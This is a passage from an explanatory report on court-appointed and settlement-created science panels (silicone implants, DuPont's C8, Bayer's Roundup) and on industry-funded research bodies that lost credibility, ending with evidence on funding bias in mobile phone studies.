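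Governments can reduce that leverage by requiring companies to share data as well as pay. The Gambling Commission already licenses the companies that pay the British levy, so it could make giving researchers anonymised betting records a condition of those licences.

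## Can a court or a legal settlement create a panel that both sides accept?

A judge can appoint neutral experts but cannot make the losing side trust them. A settlement can do more, because both sides can promise in advance to abide by the experts' answer.

In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists to examine whether silicone breast implants cause disease. Their report cut the value of thousands of lawsuits, but most of the plaintiffs' lawyers thought the process had failed. The chemical company DuPont and people living near one of its factories jointly chose a panel of three epidemiologists. DuPont then had to accept in court that its chemical could cause six diseases. When Bayer proposed a similar panel for the weedkiller Roundup in 2020, a judge objected and the company withdrew the plan within days.

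### Two questions about cause

A person who sues over a toxic substance usually has to prove both general causation, which means that the substance can cause the disease, and specific causation, which means that it caused the disease in that person. In an American civil case, each has to be more likely than not.

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 people get a disease, and 150 of every 100,000 people exposed to a chemical do. The relative risk is 1.5, and if nothing else explains the difference, the chemical can cause the disease. But 100 of the 150 exposed patients would have fallen ill anyway. Without further information, the chance that the chemical caused a given patient's illness is 50 in 150, or a third, which is too low to win in court. The chance exceeds one half only when the relative risk is above 2.

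A panel of scientists can decide once, for thousands of lawsuits, whether a substance can cause a disease. A jury normally decides whether it caused a particular person's disease, because that depends on the person's exposure, family history and other risks.

### How a judge appoints experts

Each side in an American lawsuit normally hires its own experts. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also lets a federal judge appoint neutral ones, with or without a request from a party. The judge may ask the parties for names, and the experts must agree to serve. Both sides can question them under oath before the trial and cross-examine them during it. Both can still call their own experts, so a jury is free to prefer a party's expert to the neutral one. In most civil cases the parties pay the neutral experts, in shares the judge sets.

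Judges seldom appoint their own expert witnesses. Joe Cecil studied the subject for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. In Cancer Network's *Judges Urged to Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses*, he recalled that in 1990 he and his colleagues found far more articles calling for court-appointed experts than cases in which judges had appointed them.

### Why the two sides swapped positions

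Women with silicone implants claimed that the gel had given them connective tissue diseases such as lupus, in which the immune system attacks the body. Pointer, a judge in Alabama, was given more than 27,000 of their federal lawsuits to prepare for trial. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001), the Federal Judicial Center's study of the case, describes how he came to appoint a panel.

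One of the manufacturers suggested a panel in 1994. Pointer refused because he thought it would be expensive and new research would soon make its work out of date. By 1996, judges in New York and Oregon were looking for experts of their own. The plaintiffs' lawyers feared that a series of local panels would throw out their evidence, so they asked Pointer for a national one. This time the manufacturers objected, mainly because they said he had no power to arrange testimony for other judges' trials. One plaintiffs' lawyer called the request an act of desperation and the last chance of getting the cases before juries. Neither side promised to accept the panel's conclusions.

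The Oregon judge, Robert Jones, had about 70 cases and got his answer much faster. His cousin, a biochemist, helped him find four advisers, who finished in about four months for $76,000, which the parties reluctantly paid. Because the advisers were assisting the judge and not testifying to a jury, the lawyers had only a brief chance to question them. Jones ruled in December 1996 that the plaintiffs' evidence on these diseases was too unreliable to use, but he suspended the resulting judgment until Pointer's panel reported.

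### Finding four scientists

Pointer left the search to a six-member selection panel of a law professor, two other academics and three doctors. They spent about six months telephoning hundreds of scientists. They ruled out anyone who had studied the effects of implants, because they would be judging their own work, and anyone who had taken a public position on the dispute. This excluded many of the people who knew most about the subject.

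Many toxicologists had worked for the manufacturers. Candidates often did not mention such ties on the telephone but disclosed them when the selection panel asked them to sign a conflict-of-interest form. One man said he had no conflicts, then declined to sign because a manufacturer had paid him a five-figure sum six months earlier to testify.

The selection panel unanimously nominated one person for each field, and Pointer accepted all four:

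- Betty Diamond, an immunologist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine
- Barbara Hulka, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina
- Nancy Kerkvliet, a toxicologist at Oregon State University
- Peter Tugwell, a rheumatologist at the University of Ottawa

Each appointee had turned the job down at least once. The selection panel had told candidates to expect four to six hours of work a week for about a year, but the appointees' duties lasted almost three years.

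### What the panel found

Pointer asked the panel whether existing research gave a reliable scientific basis for concluding that silicone gel implants cause or worsen these diseases, and whether other qualified scientists could reasonably disagree with the panel. The lawyers sent the panel more than 2,000 documents, and its members did their own searches and heard from invited scientists.

They reported in November 1998 and found no convincing evidence of a link. The Institute of Medicine's *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999) summarises the four chapters. Silicone affected only two of 17 animal models of autoimmune disease, and the evidence from those two was weak. Studies of women's immune systems had design flaws and showed no consistent change. Hulka's chapter combined 20 epidemiological studies and found no meaningful association between implants and any of the connective tissue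 diseases.

Her analysis could have detected relative risks of about 1.2 to 1.8, depending on the disease, so it might have missed a smaller effect. Implants would be the probable cause of an average patient's illness only if the relative risk were above 2, and her analysis would very likely have detected an effect that large.

The evidence on individual symptoms was much thinner. The panel looked for research on 48 symptoms and signs that women had reported and found no usable data on 25 of them. A plaintiff has to prove her case, so the missing research helped the manufacturers. Pointer had told the panel to leave out local complications such as ruptured implants, and the Institute of Medicine's committee was considerably more worried about those.

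Later work supported the panel. The Institute of Medicine judged that its own review, a British one and the panel's substantially agreed. The National Cancer Institute's *NCI Study Finds No Conclusive Evidence* (2004) describes a large study in which many patients reported such diseases, but two rheumatologists who checked the medical records thought few of the cases were likely to be real.

### Scientists under cross-examination

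The panel cost $939,984. The federal courts paid $733,645, because Pointer had argued that public money would show that the truth mattered more than the parties' resources. The manufacturers and the plaintiffs split the rest. They also paid about $1.16 million for two lawyers to represent the panel's members.

The members needed lawyers because Rule 706 made them witnesses. They were questioned in February 1999 and again over eight days in April, when Pointer had their testimony filmed for use in trials around the country. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for their notes, drafts and messages to one another. Some members were shocked, but one had expected the request and had deliberately overwritten each draft with the next. That may have been prudent, but it left less of a record for checking how the panel had reached its conclusions.

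The questioning revealed that Tugwell had told the selection panel about a $5,000 contribution from one manufacturer to a professional conference he was organising, but not about $500 from another. The second company had also paid him $750 to attend a half-day meeting. California Healthline's *BREAST IMPLANTS* identifies that company as Bristol-Myers Squibb and reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the court to throw out the whole panel's findings. Robert Gordon, one of those lawyers, accused nobody of deliberate wrongdoing. He objected to the undisclosed contacts rather than the money, saying they undermined "the trust of the litigants".

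Pointer refused the request. None of the contacts concerned implants, and most came after the report was public. He had allowed the panel members to deal with drug companies on other matters, because a ban would have excluded a large share of the best-qualified academics. He found Tugwell's work unbiased, but let the plaintiffs question Tugwell at length about the payments.

The ruling was reasonable, since such small sums are unlikely to have changed a conclusion that three other scientists shared. But the plaintiffs had a fair complaint about the procedure. Under the form, members had to report new conflicts to the selection panel, which had already disbanded. Nobody had checked the statistician who helped Tugwell for conflicts, and a foreign subsidiary of Bristol-Myers Squibb was funding some of the statistician's work.

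### What the report did to the lawsuits

The report lowered the price of settlements more than it sped them up. Pointer said that cases had settled at about the same rate throughout, but that claims over connective tissue and immune diseases had lost their value. The month before the report, the bankrupt manufacturer Dow Corning had offered women $12,000 to $300,000 each to drop their lawsuits. Lemonick wrote in the Time article *Burst Balloon* that the panel's findings would make that offer look much more appealing.

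Federal judges cited the report, along with other reviews, when they excluded evidence that implants cause these diseases. One judge kept the panel's findings from a jury. The jury awarded a woman $10 million, but he later overturned the award for lack of reliable scientific evidence. The filmed testimony was supposed to be the panel's main product, but editors were still working on it in March 2001, when most of the lawsuits had already settled.

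Lawyers' opinions of the panel depended on whether its findings favoured their side. Defence lawyers told Hooper and colleagues that it gave judges the confidence to reject bad science. Most plaintiffs' lawyers thought it had failed to resolve the scientific issues, though they had asked for the panel.

In a 2000 account of their experience on the panel in the New England Journal of Medicine, Hulka and her colleagues argued that courts should use such panels more often because the panels bring unbiased information into the courtroom. Most members also thought that firmer deadlines would have let them finish in a year. By contrast, Hooper and colleagues advised judges to appoint panels only in extraordinary cases.

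### The C8 settlement

DuPont used a chemical called PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. For decades the company released C8 into the air, the Ohio River and landfills, and it reached the drinking water of six districts in West Virginia and Ohio. C8 stays in the human body for years. According to the Vermont Department of Health's *C8 Health Project Summary*, residents' blood contained an average of 83 micrograms per litre, compared with 2 to 5 in the American population.

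Residents sued in 2001, and the case grew to cover nearly 80,000 people. They agreed a $107 million settlement with DuPont in November 2004. *Travis Abbott v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co* (Stranch, 2022), a federal appeals court ruling in a later case, describes its unusual terms. DuPont would pay for three independent epidemiologists, whom the two sides would choose together. For each disease they studied, the scientists would decide whether there was a "probable link", meaning that a link between C8 and the disease among the residents was more likely than not.

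The two sides chose Tony Fletcher of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, David Savitz of Brown University and Kyle Steenland of Emory University.

### New data on 69,000 people

Nobody had studied a community like this one before, so the panel would have learned little from a review of published research. The residents' side decided to pay out the settlement money through a health survey. Each person received $150 for answering questions and another $250 for giving blood. Frisbee, Brooks and colleagues (2009) report in *The C8 Health Project* that 69,030 people took part within 13 months. About 81 per cent of the adults then living in the districts took part, according to *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) Exposures and Incident Cancers among Adults*, one of the panel's studies. Because so few people refused, the panel had much less reason to worry about the kind of bias that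 affected the Interphone study of mobile phones.

A separate company ran the survey and sent duplicate blood samples to a second laboratory. The main laboratory's early readings turned out to be about 30 per cent too high, so it retested some 25,000 frozen samples. Without the duplicates, the panel might have relied on wrong figures for a third of the residents.

The blood tests showed exposure in 2005 and 2006, but a cancer might have started decades earlier. The panel therefore estimated past exposure from the factory's emissions, the movement of C8 through air and water, and where each person had lived. Its estimates for 2005 and 2006 matched the blood tests fairly well, with a correlation of 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match. It also interviewed 32,712 of the adults again and used medical records to check the illnesses they reported.

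The panel carried out 11 studies, and gave them more weight than other people's research. In 2012 it announced probable links with six diseases:

- kidney cancer
- testicular cancer
- thyroid disease
- ulcerative colitis
- high cholesterol
- high blood pressure in pregnancy, including pre-eclampsia

It found no probable link for about 50 others.

### Why the promise came first

Under the settlement, residents with one of the six diseases could sue, and DuPont could not dispute that C8 was capable of causing it. The company could still argue that something else had caused a particular person's illness. Residents with any of the other diseases lost the right to sue DuPont over them, even if later research found a link.

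In 2004 each side stood to gain from this bargain. The residents would get answers about their health and would not have to prove general causation in every trial. DuPont got a seven-year break from litigation and, as the residents' lawyers pointed out in a Supreme Court brief published by Gupta Wessler (2023), the elimination of many thousands of claims. Neither side would have signed once the results were out, because DuPont would have had no reason to give up its defence for the six diseases, nor people with other diseases to give up their claims.

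DuPont disputed how far its promise extended. About 3,500 residents with linked diseases sued, and the company lost the first three cases to reach a verdict, including awards of $1.6 million and $2 million. It appealed, arguing that the trial judge's broad reading of the settlement had "eliminated the heart of a critical defense". DuPont settled the remaining cases in February 2017, before the appeals court ruled.

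Travis Abbott, who had survived testicular cancer twice, sued later that year. DuPont wanted to present testimony that he had not been exposed to enough C8 to cause cancer. The judge excluded it because the settlement covered anyone whose water contained at least 0.05 parts per billion for a year. In his view, DuPont had already agreed not to dispute general causation for anyone with that much exposure. The jury awarded Abbott $40 million, and the appeals court upheld the verdict in 2022.

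Tauber (2022), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend manufacturers, found the ruling on exposure hard to reconcile with the facts and the law. DuPont's argument has some scientific merit, because the panel had compared people with higher and lower exposures, and a link across the whole population does not show that the smallest dose is dangerous. But the settlement also ignored dose in DuPont's favour, since a resident with one of the 50 other diseases could not sue, however high their exposure.

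The promise did not decide every case. In the same trial, the jury could not agree whether C8 had caused another resident's kidney cancer, even though the panel had linked the two. The Supreme Court declined to hear DuPont's appeal, *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Abbott*, in 2023, but the panel was not the main issue in that appeal. Justice Thomas dissented because the trial judge had used the three earlier verdicts to stop DuPont from contesting its negligence again.

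### What happens when the science moves on

The panel's members and their collaborators later reviewed its conclusions in *Evolution of evidence on PFOA and health* (Steenland, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020). They found that the evidence had become somewhat stronger for kidney cancer and weaker for thyroid disease. For kidney and testicular cancer, it was "supportive but not definitive". It is to their credit that they were willing to say that one of the links in their own work now looks weaker.

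These changes do not affect the settlement. A resident with thyroid disease can still rely on the 2012 finding, which DuPont cannot contest, but a resident with a disease that researchers link to C8 next year gets nothing. Both sides accepted that risk in exchange for a definite answer. "More likely than not" is a lower standard than many scientists would want before calling something a cause. It suited a lawsuit, but it raised the chance that some of the findings would later look doubtful.

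### Bayer's plan for Roundup

In June 2020 Bayer tried to use a panel on a much larger scale. It had bought Monsanto, the maker of Roundup, and three juries had found that the weedkiller caused users' non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Bayer agreed to pay about $10 billion, mostly to people who had already made claims. It also proposed a separate $1.25 billion deal for Roundup users who might make claims later. A panel of scientists would decide whether Roundup can cause the disease and, if so, at what level of exposure. The panel's decision would bind Bayer and every user who had not opted out.

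Vince Chhabria, the federal judge in San Francisco who had to approve the deal, expressed doubts in an order on 6 July. He questioned whether it was lawful to take the decision on general causation from judges and juries and give it to scientists. He also asked why a Roundup user would want to give up a jury trial, and the chance of punitive damages, for this process when juries had been deciding for the users.

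His most serious objection concerned people who were not yet ill. He imagined the panel finding in 2023 that Roundup does not cause cancer, and a reliable new study undermining that conclusion in 2028. A user who developed lymphoma in 2030 would still have no claim, merely because they had not opted out of a settlement ten years earlier. Bayer withdrew the plan two days after his order.

The C8 settlement also bound healthy people and ruled out any benefit from later research. But its members had lived, worked or studied in six known water districts, and most of them came forward with documents to prove it. They knew they had been exposed, and they received money, a blood test and a promise of research. Roundup's users were scattered across the country, and many had no reason to think that a legal notice about cancer concerned them, so a healthy user's failure to reply to an advertisement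 hardly shows that they accepted the panel.

Bayer proposed another plan in 2021, worth $2 billion, under which the panel's findings would not bind anyone but lawyers could use them as evidence in trials. Chhabria rejected that too, noting that Monsanto wanted a panel because the plaintiffs' experts had prevailed in three trials. The breast implant manufacturers had similarly lost interest in a national panel once local ones looked promising. A company that proposes a panel after repeated losses may be right about the science, but the other side will reasonably suspect its motives.

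### How the panels compare

Unlike HEI's standing committees, Pointer's panel and the C8 panel had to be set up from scratch, and both were slow. Implant cases continued to settle while Pointer's panel worked, so its testimony came too late for many of them. The C8 residents could not sue until their panel had finished, and some must have been seriously ill while they waited. DuPont paid for the research, but the wait also delayed its trials.

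| | Breast implant panel | C8 Science Panel | Roundup panel, as first proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the scientists? | The judge, on the advice of a selection panel | DuPont and the residents, together | Bayer and lawyers for future claimants, together |
| New research or a review? | A review, with new calculations from published studies | 11 new studies and a review | It never began work |
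| How long did it take? | About two years to report, and almost three including testimony | About seven years | Bayer expected several years |
| Did lawsuits wait? | Some judges waited for the report, but settlements continued | Yes, until the panel finished | Future claimants would have had to wait |
| Whom did the answer bind? | Nobody, though judges could rely on it | DuPont and the residents, on general causation | Bayer and every user who had not opted out |

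## Why did some bodies that called themselves independent lose credibility?

Some bodies lost credibility because sponsors, or officials who wanted sponsors' money, could bypass the safeguards. Cigarette companies' lawyers chose studies that the scientific board of the Council for Tobacco Research had not reviewed. German car makers paid for a diesel experiment that used a rigged Volkswagen. Staff at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, sought money from alcohol companies while planning a trial of moderate drinking. The National Football League (NFL) pledged money for brain research and then objected to the scientist NIH had picked. The alcohol and NFL projects each had a government partner and a foundation to handle the sponsors' money, so even the two together are not enough to protect a study.

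### The lawyers' projects at the tobacco council

By the early 1950s, medical journals had linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1954 the heads of the biggest American cigarette companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, who ran a large public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that supporting science and using it to create doubt would serve them better than avoiding it. In 1964 the committee became the Council for Tobacco Research. A press release promised that doctors and scientists independent of the industry would set its research policy.

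The council did have a scientific advisory board of outside experts. Harmon McAllister, its scientific director from 1991, described the board's work in testimony for the cigarette companies, *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia). Board members rated the applications, and he used their advice to decide which to fund and for how much. He had never worked for a tobacco company.

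In the 1970s and 1980s, top lawyers from the major firms made "special project" grants to scores of scientists and organisations without going through the board, according to internal papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson described in the Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994). The lawyers favoured scientists whose research might help the companies in court. Frontline's *Act III, Scene 3* reproduces an $855,000 budget for one such project, on measuring people's exposure to tobacco smoke in the air.

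The board's own grants may well have been sound. That would have made the special projects more useful to the lawyers, because the same council funded both, and anyone who respected the board had reason to trust the special projects too.

The details emerged some 40 years after the companies founded the committee, through leaked papers and lawsuits. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), an article in the medical journal JAMA, drew on documents from an anonymous source, Congress and a former officer of British American Tobacco. The U.S. Department of Justice (2003) later argued in a racketeering case against the industry that the companies had followed lawyers' recommendations on which special projects to approve. The judge found for the government on two counts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial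 Order*.

By then the council no longer existed. A 1998 legal settlement had required the industry to dissolve it, and it stopped funding research in 1999. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, the 2006 verdict in the racketeering case barred the companies from re-creating it in form or function.

### Volkswagen's rigged Beetle

Volkswagen, Daimler and BMW set up the European Research Group on Environment and Health in the Transport Sector in Berlin in 2007. GoAuto (2018) calls it an independent institute, but all its funders sold cars or car parts. GoAuto lists the parts supplier Bosch among them, while DW reports that the three car makers provided all the money.

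The group's main safeguard was to hire outside scientists. In 2014 the Lovelace Respiratory Research Institute in Albuquerque, New Mexico, ran an experiment for it on ten monkeys. The animals sat in airtight chambers, with cartoons to keep them occupied, and breathed exhaust from a late-model diesel Volkswagen Beetle or a 1999 Ford pickup. According to GoAuto, the aim was to prove that the latest diesel cars were much cleaner than older ones and did not harm health. Mother Jones' *German Automakers Funded Tests That Exposed Humans to Toxic Car Exhaust Pollutants* (2018) points out that such a result might have helped the car makers keep European tax breaks for diesel fuel.

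The question was reasonable, and HEI had asked much the same one about new American truck engines. But the car was a poor choice, because Volkswagen had fitted the Beetle with the software it used in some 11 million diesel vehicles to cheat on official emission tests. The software made a car look clean in a laboratory, so even a good result would have shown little about the exhaust people breathe in the street.

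According to GoAuto, neither the Lovelace scientists nor Daimler and BMW knew about the software. Honest researchers could therefore have followed the plan exactly and still reached a misleading answer. Fortune (2018) reported that BMW said it had played no part in designing the study. At HEI, a sponsor's absence from the design would be a sign of independence, because a committee with no stake in the result oversees the work. The German group's sponsors all had the same stake in the result, and no regulator was paying half the costs and questioning the work.

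Accounts of the result differ. Fortune (2018) wrote that the Beetle had polluted more than the old Ford and the companies decided not to release the findings. BioEdge describes the study as inconclusive. If Fortune is right, the companies withheld a result that contradicted their case for diesel. An inconclusive result would have been less embarrassing, but researchers should still have published it, if only to stop others from repeating a badly designed experiment.

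The sponsors closed the group in June 2017, seven months before The New York Times exposed the monkey test. German newspapers then reported that the group had also commissioned experiments at Aachen University in which people inhaled pollutants found in car exhaust. Daimler promised to investigate.

### Selling a trial to the drinks industry

The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial began with a good scientific question, whether light drinking protects the heart. Many older studies found that light drinkers have healthier hearts than non-drinkers. But some non-drinkers are former drinkers, who may have quit because they were ill, and studies that allow for this find a smaller benefit or none. The trial would avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to one drink a day or none.

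The trial was to cost about $100 million. Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant process irregularities’* (2018) puts the government's contribution at $20 million and private donations at $67.7 million. The donors included Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard. The companies' money went to the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, which raises private funds for NIH's work. NIH's alcohol institute ran the competition for the grant, and outside scientists reviewed the applications.

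The companies had heard the plan before the competition opened. In 2013, two researchers approached Diageo about a trial. That winter, scientists presented the idea over a working lunch at a beer industry convention in Philadelphia and at two meetings at the headquarters of the Distilled Spirits Council, a trade group. An official from the alcohol institute then asked for money and told executives that the research could not happen without them, according to a New York Times article republished by WRAL. Government scientists also told executives that the trial could produce strong enough evidence to recommend alcohol "as part of a healthy diet", as BMJ's *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry “bias”* (2018) reported.

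In February 2015, Kenneth Mukamal of Harvard, who became the trial's lead investigator, and institute staff edited an email to an industry group. According to another Times article on WRAL, their text listed "showing that moderate drinking is safe" among the trial's important findings. The trial started three years later.

*Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge, 2020) analysed the emails that NIH released. Companies and their trade groups asked whether the trial would record breast cancer, whether it would exclude women with a family history of the disease, and how the researchers would communicate bad results. One executive suggested narrowing the age range. The companies also wanted the alcohol institute to have a central role so that other scientists would be more likely to accept the findings. They were paying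 partly for the government's involvement, which was supposed to reassure the public.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the companies, officials and researchers produced a biased design together. In their examples, executives asked questions and made suggestions, but no company got the design changed. The companies may not have needed to change it, because officials and researchers who have to win over a sponsor can choose a design it will like before it asks for anything.

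Other experts whom NIH consulted found that the design could have missed serious harms. The trial had too few participants and too short a follow-up to give a meaningful answer about cancer, and its main measure of heart disease left out heart failure. If a daily drink prevented ten heart attacks among 1,000 people but caused six cases of heart failure and six cancers, it would cause two more illnesses than it prevented. But drinking would look beneficial in a trial that counted the heart attacks, left out the heart failure and was too small to detect the cancers.

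### How the inquiry ended the trial

After its own inquiry, NIH concluded that staff had "effectively steered funding" to their preferred investigator, according to PBS (2018). Outside reviewers had warned about the industry's involvement, but a staff member advised ignoring them, according to Scientific American's *Controversial Alcohol Study Cancelled by U.S. Health Agency*. Staff also hid key facts from the foundation, according to Healio (2018). Although the foundation could hold the companies' money, it could hardly police contacts that officials hid from it.

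NIH suspended the trial on 10 May 2018, when it had 105 participants. In June Anheuser-Busch InBev withdrew, saying the controversy over its sponsorship threatened the study's credibility, according to KFF Health News' *Beer Giant Pulls Funding Pledge For NIH Study Following Controversy*. A week later NIH's advisers voted unanimously to end the trial, and the agency did so. It had spent $4 million of public money and $11.8 million of donations, about $150,000 per participant. The researchers stand by the scientific integrity of their decisions.

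The health effects of moderate drinking are still uncertain. A review described in the National Academies' *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts* reached no conclusion with high certainty, largely because there was no randomised trial to include. A trial now under way in Spain, with public money from the European Research Council, compares giving up alcohol with continuing to drink moderately. By November 2025 it had enrolled more than 7,500 drinkers aged 50 or over, according to *The Mediterranean diet and cardiovascular disease*. Although it differs from the American trial, it casts doubt on the American officials' claim that nobody could study the subject without the industry's money.

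### The league that disliked the winner

In 2012, soon after the suicide of the linebacker Junior Seau, the NFL promised NIH $30 million for brain research. Scientists had linked repeated blows to the head with chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE), a degenerative brain disease, so the findings could cost the league a great deal of money. As in the drinking trial, the money was to pass through NIH's foundation. The agreement also gave the league no say in who received grants.

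The first projects went ahead without a public quarrel. In 2015, however, NIH awarded a major study on diagnosing CTE in living people to a researcher who had criticised the league, and the NFL objected. Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee investigated and concluded in a May 2016 report that the league had improperly tried to influence the choice (summarised in *Democratic Committee Investigation Finds NFL Improperly Attempted to Influence NIH*, 2016). According to an NPR report carried by WGBH (2017), the investigators found that the league had tried to steer the money towards a doctor with connections to it.

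The NFL rejected the allegations and said it had raised its concerns through the appropriate channels. The report came from one party's staff, so some caution is reasonable. But ABC7 News reported that Walter Koroshetz, who directed the NIH institute responsible for the study, told the investigators that he "was aware of no other instance" of a private donor trying to intervene in grant selection.

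The league could not choose the scientist, but it avoided funding a critic, and taxpayers covered the cost. NINDS's *Statement on CTE Research* says that NIH kept its chosen researcher and paid for the study from its own budget, leaving the scientific work unchanged. The Democrats' report also found that NIH had preserved the integrity of its review, but criticised the foundation for failing as an intermediary.

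Like the trade association behind Wireless Technology Research, the NFL did not hand over all the money it had promised. In July 2017 four Democratic members of the committee wrote that the league had still not paid $18 million of the $30 million. The sports network ESPN put the unspent amount at $16 million. NIH let the agreement lapse that August, but said it would welcome a simple gift from the league if the terms left NIH broad freedom to choose the research. The NFL decided to run its own research instead, according to *NFL to Conduct Own CTE, Brain Research; Partnership with NIH Ends* (Chiari, 2017).

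That freed the league from NIH's selection rules, but it also made the league easy to criticize. Ann McKee, whose study that summer found CTE in 110 of the 111 NFL players' brains it examined, told NPR that the league "directs funding only to research they approve of".

### Would HEI's rules have prevented this?

HEI has a rule against most of these abuses, but a determined sponsor would still have some options.

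| What went wrong | HEI's rule against it | What could still happen at HEI |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers chose tobacco studies outside the scientific board | The Research Committee selects the studies, and sponsors' employees cannot join it | A sponsor could pay for its own studies elsewhere |
| Car makers reportedly withheld the monkey results | HEI publishes every result | Little, once a study is complete |
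| Volkswagen's car was rigged | Outside auditors check the data and the way the team collected them | The data could be accurate but come from a rigged machine |
| NIH staff steered the drinking trial to a chosen researcher | Researchers compete, outside experts score the applications, and the Research Committee decides | Sponsors could influence the question before the competition opens |
| The NFL objected to the winner of a grant | Sponsors have no say in selection and renew their support for a whole five-year plan | A sponsor could leave, or pay less, at the next renewal |

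Paying for studies elsewhere is the least worrying of these practices. Engine makers did this when they funded reanalyses of the miners study, and HEI could not have stopped them. That work was clearly not HEI's own, but the grants that tobacco lawyers chose came from the same council as the grants its board chose, so people could confuse the two.

HEI might well have missed the rigged Beetle, because its auditors check the figures, and the figures could have been accurate. HEI chose the engine for its rat experiment at random, which stops a manufacturer from supplying one specially prepared engine, but not from installing the same software in every engine it makes. To detect the software, researchers would have had to measure the car's exhaust on the road as well as in the laboratory, and HEI's general rules do not require that.

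The drinking trial shows a more serious gap, because the damage occurred at a stage in which HEI also lets sponsors take part. When commenting on a draft call for applications, a company could argue for a narrow definition of harm or a short study, and researchers applying for the money would have to follow whatever the final call specified.

HEI has some protection even then. Its sponsors fund a whole programme, so its staff have less need to win funding for a single study by promising a welcome result. EPA also sees the draft, and a regulator would normally want a study to look for harm. But that protection is weaker when the government body and the industry want the same thing, as NIH's alcohol institute and the drinks companies did. If both sponsors favoured a weak design, the Research Committee would have to resist them. The Review Committee could point out the fault in its commentary,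 but only after HEI had paid for the study.

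## Do joint funding and firewalls reduce bias, and do people trust the results more?

There is little direct evidence that rules like HEI's reduce bias, though they ought to. The closest evidence comes from experiments on mobile phones. Experiments funded only by companies reported far fewer effects than publicly funded ones, while the results of jointly funded experiments were closer to those of the publicly funded ones. There were too few experiments to show that joint funding made the difference.

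The evidence on public trust is stronger and less encouraging. In survey experiments, people expected research to be less fair when a food company took part, and telling them about safeguards only partly reduced this effect.

### Who paid for the phone experiments

In *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects* (2006), Huss, Egger and colleagues looked for a funding effect in 59 laboratory experiments published between 1995 and 2005. In each experiment, researchers exposed volunteers to the kind of radio waves that phones emit and measured outcomes such as brain activity, memory or hormone levels. The team left out an experiment funded by a maker of radiation shields, a company that would profit if phones were dangerous.

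Huss and colleagues counted an experiment as showing an effect if it reported at least one statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. They also rated each experiment's quality.

| Who paid | Experiments | Showed an effect | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Adequate randomisation | Volunteers and assessors blinded | Adequate statistics |
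|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry only | 12 | 33% | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.78) | 83% | 8% | 25% |
| Public bodies or charities | 11 | 82% | 1 (the baseline) | 64% | 27% | 27% |
| Both | 14 | 71% | 0.56 (0.08 to 3.80) | 93% | 57% | 50% |
| Not stated | 22 | 77% | 0.76 (0.12 to 4.70) | 41% | 14% | 5% |

Four industry-funded experiments showed an effect and eight did not, so the odds were 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. For publicly funded experiments they were 9 ÷ 2, or 4.5. Dividing 0.5 by 4.5 gives the odds ratio of 0.11.

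The gap is more striking because industry-funded experiments typically measured 17 or 18 outcomes, while publicly funded ones measured ten. If phones had no effect and the outcomes were unrelated, about 59 per cent of experiments with 17 or 18 outcomes would produce at least one significant result by chance, as would about 40 per cent of those with ten. Industry-funded experiments showed effects less often than expected by chance, and publicly funded ones showed them about twice as often as expected. The chance figures are only a rough guide, because outcomes in a real experiment are usually related, which lowers them.

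Companies may have withheld unwelcome results, but they also paid for different kinds of research. None of the industry-funded experiments tested memory or other mental abilities, and only a third placed the antenna next to the ear, compared with almost three-quarters of the publicly funded ones. The industry-funded experiments were also older, with a median publication year of 1998 rather than 2002. Huss and colleagues adjusted for several of these differences, but they had too few experiments to adjust for more than one at a time.

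The gap also doesn't show which side was right. If a short exposure to a phone has no effect, the industry-funded experiments were closer to the truth. Huss and colleagues acknowledged that public bodies and charities might be more likely to fund researchers with an environmentalist agenda, who could overestimate the effects.

### What the mixed group can and cannot show

The jointly funded experiments had the best quality scores and reported effects more than twice as often as the industry-funded ones. Supporters of joint funding would hope for this result, but a difference this large between groups of 14 and 12 experiments would arise by chance about one time in nine. The confidence interval for the jointly funded group also includes 0.11, the figure for the industry-funded group.

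Funders do not choose studies at random, either. A company may join a project only after a public agency's reviewers have approved it, in which case the review explains the higher quality. It may also prefer to share costs with a leading laboratory that would have blinded its volunteers regardless of who paid. Researchers could separate these explanations only by randomly assigning funders to teams that agreed to run the same experiment.

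The mixed group is also weak evidence about firewalls, because it includes any experiment with money from both sides. A study whose company sponsor helped write the paper would be grouped with one from Britain's mobile phone programme, where an independent committee chose the projects.

### Two experiments behind a firewall

van Nierop, Röösli and colleagues (2010), in *Source of funding in experimental studies of mobile phone use on health*, added 75 experiments published between 2005 and 2009, this time judging results from the abstracts alone. Their odds ratios correspond to effects in one of nine industry-funded experiments, nine of 33 publicly funded ones and six of 14 with mixed funding. Combining both periods and adjusting for the year of publication, they put the odds ratio for industry funding at 0.20 (0.05 to 0.85) and for mixed funding at 1.89 (0.68 to 5.27).

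Two of the 14 "mixed" experiments received money from the telecommunications industry, with the researchers' university acting as a firewall. Van Nierop and colleagues put them in the mixed group because the sponsors might have influenced the design but probably not the data or the report. Both experiments reported effects.

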